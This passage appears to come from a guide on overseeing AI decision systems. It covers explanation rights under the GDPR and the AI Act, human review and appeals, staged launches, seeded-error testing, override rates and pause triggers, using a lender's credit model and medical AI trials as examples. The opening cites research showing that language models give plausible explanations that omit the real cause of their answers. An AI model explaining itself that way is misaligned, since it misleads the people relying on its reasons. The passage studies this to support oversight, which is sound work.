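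Turpin and colleagues showed how plausible such false reasons can be in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models often chose A on new questions and gave arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, and they were explaining their own answers. A language model that explains another system's score has even less access to the cause.

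The lender can therefore use a language model to improve the wording of a letter, but should take the reasons from the decision record. If the letter gives income as the reason, staff can test this by changing the income to $3,467 and running the system again. If the estimate falls from 40% to 6%, income was enough to account for the refusal. If it falls only to 25%, the letter has left out something important.

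### What people in the EU can ask

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The customer asked the credit agency how it had reached its result. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

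The court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. For example, the lender could write: "With an income of $3,467 a month, the estimate would have been 6%, and the system would have approved the loan."

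The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company in this position must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. A lender that buys its scoring system should therefore make sure its contract requires the provider to supply the information needed to explain a decision. The GDPR normally allows one month for a reply, and it also gives people the right to get a copy of their data and have it corrected.

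Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right covers decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also applies where an officer considered the output and made the final decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It does not itself require the deployer to decide again.

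The date Article 86 starts to apply to credit scoring is debatable, because the EU postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 but Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act. A lender that already gives the explanation the court described in 2025 would have little to add.

### What the second officer needs to know

A second officer with the same file and the same recommendation will probably reach the same result. A review is most useful when the second officer has facts that the first did not. In an earlier example, an applicant had no income for three months after donating a kidney to a sister, and the reviewer would need to know the reason for that gap.

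| Fact | Why the first decision missed it | Where the reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The $800 is weekly pay | The system misread the payslip | The payslip, and a deposit of $800 every Friday |
| The system misreads this employer's payslips | Nobody had reported the fault | The risk analyst's list of known faults |
| The gap in income followed a kidney donation | The application form did not ask | A call with the applicant, and a hospital letter |
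| The donor is back at full pay | The bank statements end before the return to work | A new payslip |

Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, reviewers were to choose the type of review that could change the result. If the system had malfunctioned, they could correct it and rerun the decision, as the payslip case requires. If it had lacked important information or the circumstances had been unusual, they would look at new evidence. The kidney donor needs the second approach because every figure in the file was right.

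One example in the draft is less helpful. A shop customer is refused a store card at the till and asks for a review. The reviewer only has to confirm that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the limit. That may be adequate if the customer has nothing to add. But the lender's system also worked as designed when it refused the kidney donor, so the same check would confirm that refusal, even though an officer with the hospital letter might reverse it. The officer should find out what the applicant disputes before choosing how to review the decision.

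The officer should read the applicant's explanation and the new documents before looking at the original estimate. Mondaq reports that the October draft barred automated decision systems from performing the review, though tools that only summarised or organised information could assist. The reply should name the evidence, as in "Your payslip and bank statements show that you earn $800 a week. We have corrected your income and approved the loan." If the officer confirms a refusal, the reply should be equally specific, because "we reviewed your case and our decision stands" does not show that anyone read the hospital letter.

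The timing of a review matters more for some decisions than for a refused loan. The adopted Colorado rules also cover debt collection, and the August draft required deployers to suspend an adverse decision during a review where possible. A lender that sends a debt to collectors while an officer is still checking it may do harm that it cannot later undo.

### Why appeals miss most mistakes

A review on request helps only people who ask for one. Some refused applicants apply to another lender instead. Others assume the computer was right, cannot take time off work to find documents, or are afraid of drawing attention to themselves. Those who do ask are more likely to be confident, well informed or certain of the facts. Applicants the system wrongly approves have no reason to complain until they cannot make the payments.

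KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed government data on Medicare Advantage, the privately run health plans for older and disabled Americans. In 2023, insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for approval of treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed, so appeals changed only about one denial in ten. The data cover decisions made with and without AI, and do not show how many of the other denials were wrong.

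Appeal and reversal rates are central to a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's AI tool, nH Predict. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home. The families of two deceased patients sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used the estimates in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying for care too early. They also allege that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

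In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plan documents had stated that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true, so the judge did not find that the tool had wrongly denied anyone care. In early 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and no court had ruled on whether the allegations were true.

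The 90% figure, even if accurate, does not establish the tool's error rate, though news reports have sometimes reported it that way. If an insurer issues 10,000 denials and patients appeal 20 and win 18, those 18 wins are 90% of the appeals but 0.18% of the denials. The insurer could have made anywhere from 18 mistakes, if every other denial was right, to 9,998, if every denial that nobody appealed was wrong. The appeals alone cannot show where in that range the true number falls.

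### What a reversal rate can mean

The lender can get very different reversal rates from the same original decisions. Under the narrower referral rule, about 364 wrong decisions a month remain after the officers' work. Suppose 200 of these are refusals, out of 3,000 refusals in total. The table shows what could happen to these refusals.

| Letter and review | Requests | Reversals | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals left |
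|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear letter, careful review | 80 | 18 | 22.5% | 182 |
| Vague letter, careful review | 8 | 6 | 75% | 194 |
| Clear letter, hurried review | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 198 |

The vague letter produces the highest rate because only people with very strong cases persist. The 75% figure does not prove that the system is terrible or that the appeals process is generous. The hurried review's rate makes the decisions look accurate, although officers have left nearly every mistake in place.

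A careful decision can still be reversed. The decision to refuse the kidney donor, for example, was reasonable on the evidence then in the file. The lender should therefore record whether each reversal came from a misread document, new evidence or a different judgement about the same facts. If most came from new evidence, the application form may need another question. If officers often disagree about the same facts, the lending policy may be unclear.

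The August draft stated that a full reversal indicates a meaningful review. That is fair for a single case, but a target for reversals would encourage officers to approve loans that applicants cannot afford. To interpret the reversal rate, the lender has to examine refusals that nobody challenged. A second officer could reconsider 50 of them a month, chosen at random, without knowing whether the applicant had asked for a review.

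Appeals are much better at revealing a repeated fault than at correcting each mistake. In the first row, 24 of the 200 wrongly refused applicants (12%) asked for a review. If the payslip fault causes 80 wrong refusals and applicants ask at the same rate, the lender will receive about ten requests. It needs only one of these to discover the cause and find the other 79 files.

The lender should then reopen all 79 without waiting for the applicants to ask. At 12 minutes each, this takes about 16 hours and costs $474. Under Colorado law, applicants have to request a review, so a lender that made corrections only for those who complained might comply with that part of the law, but the others would still believe they had been refused because they earned too little.

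## Launching in stages and measuring whether the controls work

The lender has tested its officers and its referral rule on past files, but it has not yet seen how they work together on live applications. A staged launch limits the harm if they work badly. The system first runs without affecting anyone, then handles a small share of applications, and takes on the rest only if the results are good enough.

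### Shadow running

In shadow running, the system processes live applications while officers decide them without seeing its output. Hospitals call this silent deployment or a silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A model predicted how long each child would stay, and the hospital stored its predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians. The predictions could not influence how long the children stayed, so they could be compared fairly with the actual lengths of stay.

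A test on past files uses data already collected, so it doesn't test how the data arrive. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that shadow running also reveals whether the data arrive reliably and on time, and whether the number of alerts is manageable. The lender might discover that a tenth of bank statements arrive after the system has produced its estimate, or that its rule refers 3,000 applications a month instead of the planned 2,000.

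When an officer and the system disagree, either may be wrong, so the lender should not count every disagreement as a system error. In the lender's earlier test, officers working alone were right on 90% of files where the system was right and 70% where it was wrong. At those rates, a month of shadow running would produce 1,360 disagreements, and the system would be right in 940 of them. Officers and the system would also agree on the wrong answer 180 times. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which AI and hospital staff extracted the same quality measures from patients' records. Staff had made the mistake in nearly half of the discrepancies. The lender therefore needs senior officers to examine a random sample of files in full, including files on which officers and the system agree.

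Shadow running cannot show whether the system saves staff time. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about pathologists. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, medicine also has no formal guidelines for silent trials, and some trials have measured things of little use to clinicians.

### A limited group chosen at random

In the next stage, the lender sends one application in five through the new process, and officers decide the rest as before. Its software randomly assigns each applicant to one of the two processes when they open the application form, so the form can show the AI notice only to applicants in the new process.

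The applications that officers still decide alone are as important to the measurement as those that go through the new process. Suppose 11% of decisions were wrong in the months before the launch, and only 4% are wrong in the new process. In a before-and-after comparison, the system appears to reduce wrong decisions by seven percentage points. But suppose a large payroll company began sending income figures directly to lenders in the same month, and wrong decisions in the old process fell to 8%. The system then accounts for only four of the seven points. If senior officers examine 400 files from each group in full, the 95% interval for the four-point difference runs from about one point to seven. At 30 minutes a file, the examination costs $12,000, as much as a month's review of referred applications.

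Random assignment treats similar applicants differently, and some people will object to that. Without it, though, the lender would put everyone through a process that may be worse than the old one, with no reliable way of finding out. The lender can reduce the unfairness by keeping this stage short and offering both groups the same right to reconsideration.

Officers who work on both groups may also carry habits from one to the other. If they learn from the new screen to check payslips more carefully, the old process improves too, and the measured difference shrinks. A lender with 12 branches can avoid this by launching in three branches each month and comparing them with the branches still waiting. It should draw lots for the order, because if the most enthusiastic managers went first, the results would partly reflect their enthusiasm. With only 12 branches, however, one unusual branch can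 distort the result.

TRICORDER, the trial of AI stethoscopes, found no significant gain in its randomised comparison, although the comparison of patients whom doctors chose to examine looked excellent. Hospitals can run a randomised trial as part of an ordinary launch. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patients' records. One health system introduced it through a randomised trial, then a limited launch, then general availability. The study followed general use for only 29 days, and according to the paper, other AI and quality-improvement projects running at the same time will make later changes hard to attribute to Scout.

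### Conditions for moving on

The lender sets its conditions before it sees any results, because a manager who has already announced a launch date will find reasons to accept a disappointing figure.

| To move to | The lender requires |
|---|---|
| The limited group | Complete data, on time, for at least 99% of applications |
| | No more than 2,200 referrals a month |
| | No more than 28 wrong recommendations in a random sample of 400 |
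| Wider use | Fewer wrong decisions than in the comparison group, by more than chance would explain |
| | At least 28 of 50 planted errors caught by officers |
| | An answer within two working days for 95% of applicants |
| Either stage | A successful practice day without the system |

The limit of 28 wrong recommendations allows for chance variation. A system with a true error rate of 6% would pass about 83% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would pass about 2% of the time.

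*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for introducing medical AI, also calls for each step to have named clinical and technical owners, a plan for going back, and a record of the remaining risks. It stresses that a successful silent run does not by itself justify going live. At the lender, the risk analyst prepares the figures, the head of lending decides, and the compliance officer can refuse. They can also stop at an intermediate stage. Poursoltan and colleagues note that more automation is not always the right goal, and that having a person review each output may be the best permanent arrangement.

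### Keeping the old process ready

Deciding all 476 applications a day by hand takes about 95 hours of work, or 19 full-time officers. Once the system is in general use, the lender will have four or five officers. It should keep its existing officers until the limited stage is over, because it can't easily rehire them if the results are poor.

After that, the lender needs a cheaper fallback. Former officers who have moved to other teams can each decide a few applications a month to stay in practice, and the lender can prepare a notice telling applicants that answers will take longer. It also has to keep the old forms and lending rules usable and maintain its access to the credit agencies. A practice day will show what it has forgotten, such as a password stored only in the new software.

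### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has published the plan and early results of a staged launch with far higher stakes. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through an AI service run by the company Doctronic. The state waived some of its rules to allow the trial.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) sets out three phases for a trial in which an AI renews prescriptions. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the AI has issued it. In phase three, doctors check only a random sample, along with the cases the AI passes to them. Each later phase begins only if the previous one has shown consistent safety. The company reports monthly, and the state can change or cancel the trial.

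According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the first two phases cover 250 and then 1,000 requests in each group of medicines. The first batch may be too small to reveal a rare error. If one renewal in 500 were dangerous, a batch of 250 would have a 61% chance of containing none. The chance of seeing at least one over all 1,250 requests would be 92%, but by then patients would have been receiving medicines before any doctor had reviewed the renewals.

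After about three months, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where doctors and the AI had disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the trial to stop. The state refused, saying a doctor was still reviewing every decision. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that in July Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that doctors were still approving each renewal in October, so the trial's conditions seem to have delayed full automation.

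The results are harder to interpret than the phases. Nonalgorithmic, citing local journalists who obtained the company's data, reports 2,317 requests from January to September and says the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Origo reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other cases, the AI recommended getting more information, which doctors found justified 69% of the time and too cautious 31%. These figures imply about 85% agreement overall, compared with the company's 97%. The two rates may cover different months or count agreement differently, which is a good reason to define agreement before a launch.

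An average can also hide the cases that matter most. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors who looked at the case disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the results for the state.

The trial's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) admits that precise national data are limited, but argues that doctors often approve ordinary renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests. If so, the AI could disagree with careful reviewers and still be safer than ordinary practice. Assigning some patients at random to ordinary renewal would have tested this. The state also postponed most measures of benefit to later phases, so it may have to decide whether to stop requiring doctors' approval before it knows what patients gain from the service.

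### What the override rate hides

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest measure to collect once people act on a system's output. In the notation of the formula for the value of review, reviewers correct *e·d* of all outputs and spoil (1 − *e*)·*f*, so

override rate = *e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The table applies this to 10,000 cases in which 6% of recommendations are wrong.

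| | Weaker reviewers (*d* = 50%, *f* = 2%) | Better reviewers (*d* = 70%, *f* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 300 | 420 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 188 | 94 |
| Override rate | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 488 | 274 |

The override rates are almost the same, although the weaker reviewers end up with nearly twice as many wrong decisions. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If the weaker reviewers' override rate rose from 4.9% to 7.8%, the system's error rate might have doubled to 12%. But the override rate would be almost the same if the reviewers had instead become more suspicious and were wrongly overriding 5% of correct recommendations.

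Published override rates are poor benchmarks. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found that only four reported override rates, which ranged from 12% to 38%. Without the systems' error rates, nobody can tell whether a 38% override rate reflects careful clinicians or a poor product.

### Seeded errors

The lender can tell the two groups apart by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue. Counting how many of the errors the officers catch gives a direct estimate of *d*.

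The lender needs a fair number of cases to estimate the catch rate well. If officers catch 35 of 50 seeded files, the catch rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%. If they catch 140 of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. Fifty seeded files a month take ten hours of officers' time and cost $300, so the lender can reach 200 in four months. An individual officer who catches seven out of ten could have a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%, so the lender should report results for the team and not use them to rank officers.

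The lender tests officers on copies of closed files and never changes the output on a live application, so that no real applicant's outcome depends on whether an officer passes. It replaces the name and other identifying details in each copy and adds a wrong recommendation. The software gives the copy a hidden mark and blocks any letter, payment or report to a credit agency. If the officer tries to phone the applicant, the software reveals that the file is a test and records what the officer had found by then.

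The errors in the test files should resemble those the system makes, such as reading a weekly payslip as a monthly one. An absurd error, such as an income of $8 million, would make the officers seem better at catching errors than they are, and one they couldn't detect from the file would be unfair to them. The lender tells staff beforehand that the queue contains test files, though not which ones, and explains each missed error soon after the decision. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, then notifies the screener that the image was a test.

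Seeding has two limits. Officers who know about the tests may read more carefully, which is good for applicants but makes the catch rate hard to compare with that of a lender that does not test. And the lender can seed only the kinds of error it already knows about.

Seeded errors also don't measure *f*, because they include no right recommendations that officers could wrongly override. Under the narrower referral rule, officers override about 268 recommendations a month. If a senior officer examines 100 of those overrides and finds that six were mistakes, about 16 of the 268 were. Officers saw 1,640 right recommendations, so *f* is about 16 out of 1,640, or 1%.

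### Time, groups, complaints and inputs

Minutes per case can fall because officers have learned to use the screen or because they have stopped reading, so the lender should look at the time alongside the catch rate. It should also count the work the system creates elsewhere. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* makes this argument about software that writes doctors' notes, where any time saved on typing has to be weighed against time spent correcting the draft and problems for colleagues who rely on it later. At the lender, a faster email reply saves no time if the customer then phones to ask what it meant.

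*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital or for one type of patient. Suppose 500 of the lender's 10,000 applicants are paid weekly, and the error rate on their recommendations rises from 6% to 20%. The overall error rate rises only from 6% to 6.7%. A random sample of 200 files would include about ten of these applicants, too few to show the change, so the lender should draw an extra sample from each group it is worried about. If it tests 20 groups every month at the usual 5% significance level, about one a month will look unusual by chance, so it should examine more files before acting.

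Complaints arrive sooner than most other evidence and often point to the cause of a problem. Utah removed several medicines from its list for AI prescribing, including one for irregular heartbeat, after safety complaints, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*. But the number of complaints, like the reversal rate on appeal, depends on who knows enough to complain, so a month with few complaints does not show that decisions were right.

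Drift is a change in the data a system receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome, after developers have built the system. A model can therefore behave differently even though no one has modified it, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes. The lender can detect some drift by watching the inputs. Suppose the system normally records an income below $1,000 a month for 200 applicants. If it misreads one employer's new payslips and wrongly adds 80 applicants to that group, the group grows by 40%, which is much easier to notice than the small rise in total refusals.

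A change in inputs doesn't prove that the system is making mistakes, since an advertising campaign aimed at students would also bring in more applicants with low incomes. AEGIS, a framework for medical AI from researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet, uses one set of rules to determine whether a new version may go live and a separate alarm to show when the current version needs a closer look, according to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*. The lender can likewise test every update from the provider on several hundred stored files before accepting it.

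### Examining a random sample in full

The most reliable and most expensive measure is to have senior officers examine randomly chosen files in full, without seeing the system's output or the earlier decision. The choice has to be random because people tend to pick files that already look odd. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations, warns that ad hoc review by clinicians is likely to miss important failures.

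The lender needs samples of both referred and unreferred applications to estimate its overall error rate. If 3% of the 8,000 unreferred decisions and 6.2% of the 2,000 officer-reviewed decisions are wrong, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 6.2%, or about 3.6%. This rate covers the system and the officers together, and it matters most to applicants.

Waiting to see who repays takes up to 24 months, and it leaves out the 3,000 applicants a month whom the lender refuses, because they never get a loan to repay. A lender that looks only at repayments will therefore miss all its wrong refusals, and it could reduce the number of wrong approvals it sees simply by refusing more people.

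Even among borrowers, repayment can make a useful warning look false. Suppose the system estimates a 13% risk, the officer offers a smaller loan and the borrower repays it. The warning looks false, although it may have led the officer to offer a loan the borrower could repay. Poursoltan and colleagues describe the same problem in hospitals. If a model flags patients at risk and nurses then prevent the harm, the flagged patients do well and the model appears to have been wrong.

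Two kinds of evidence can partly make up for the missing outcomes. A full examination can show that a refusal was wrong on the evidence, but not how the applicant would have handled the loan. Credit agency records show how some refused applicants managed loans from other lenders, but those loans had different terms, and the people who got them were probably the stronger applicants.

The lender could also approve a few applicants at random from just above its 10% limit. Suppose it makes 50 such loans a month for a year, after an officer checks that each borrower can afford the instalments. If 72 of the 600 borrowers default, the true rate is probably between 10% and 15%, which would support the system's estimates. But defaults harm borrowers as well as the lender, so the lender should keep these loans small and stop early if losses are worse than expected.

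### What happens after launch in practice

In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) cites an unnamed review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live goes further than this finding, because a hospital may monitor a system without describing this in a research article. Twelve studies are also a small sample.

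Larger reviews have similar findings. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists which measures should trigger action as an open research question. A deployer therefore has no proven set of thresholds to copy.

### Logs and incident reports

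From December 2027, the AI Act will require deployers of credit-scoring systems, which it classes as high-risk, to monitor those systems and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. According to the European Commission's page on Article 26, deployers must also pass relevant findings to the provider, and the period for keeping logs must suit the system's purpose. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the records those rules already require.

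Six months of logs is too short for the lender to learn from its decisions, because its score predicts default over 24 months. Colorado also requires records for three years, so the lender should keep logs for at least that long where data protection law allows. An automatic log may also omit what the officer saw and did. Scout keeps fuller logs, which include each response with its sources, cost and user feedback. Staff can use them to recheck old tasks after a model change and identify the users affected by a defect. This matters because only two of Scout's 752 reusable tasks had passed central review for use across the organisation.

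A deployer that can't reach the provider to report a serious incident takes on the provider's reporting duties under Article 73. As adopted in 2024, that article generally requires a report within 15 days after the company learns of the incident, and sooner in the most serious cases. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so a fault that led the lender to refuse women unlawfully could qualify.

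### When the lender pauses its system

*Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends that a monitoring plan set in advance what staff measure, how often, who is responsible, and what action each result triggers. The lender's plan contains these triggers.

| Signal | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals recommended in one day | More than 190 out of 476 (normally about 143) | The software holds all refusal letters until the risk analyst has looked, by the next working day |
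| Monthly random sample of 200 unreferred files | 11 wrong (normally about six) | Senior officers examine another 200 within five working days |
| The same sample | 30 wrong | The head of lending stops the whole system that day |
| One type of application | Ten wrong out of 50 examined in full, or five refusals with the same cause | Officers decide all applications of that type without the system |
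| Seeded errors | Fewer than 28 of 50 caught | The lender postpones any wider use and finds the cause within a week |
| Logs | Missing for more than 1% of a day's decisions | The system stops until they work again |

If the error rate is still 3%, about 4% of monthly samples will contain 11 or more wrong recommendations, or roughly one sample every two years. If the rate has doubled to 6%, about two-thirds of samples will. A team that still catches 70% of errors has about a 1% chance of missing the target for seeded errors, while a team whose rate has fallen to 50% has a 76% chance.

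The trigger for a full stop is much higher because officers also make mistakes. At the rates in the lender's test, officers working alone would decide about 11% of the unreferred applications wrongly. If the lender stopped the system at an error rate of 6%, applicants would wait longer and get more wrong decisions. If 30 decisions in a sample of 200 are wrong, the true error rate is very probably above 11%. A lender with a better manual process should set a lower trigger.

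A partial pause needs less evidence because it is less disruptive. The new payslip format would add only about two errors to the monthly random sample, so the total would still be below 11 about four times in five. But if one officer reports the format, the analyst searches for other applications with the same payslip format, and officers take over those applications if the analyst finds five matching refusals.

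The AI Act will require suspending a system that appears to put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, even if the system makes fewer mistakes on average than officers do.

Anyone who wants to keep the system running after a trigger has to give written reasons, and the compliance officer has to agree. Before restarting it, the lender finds the cause, tests the correction on the affected files and reopens the decisions that were wrong. The system then runs in shadow mode on the affected type of application until it has processed 50 of them with no more than three wrong recommendations.
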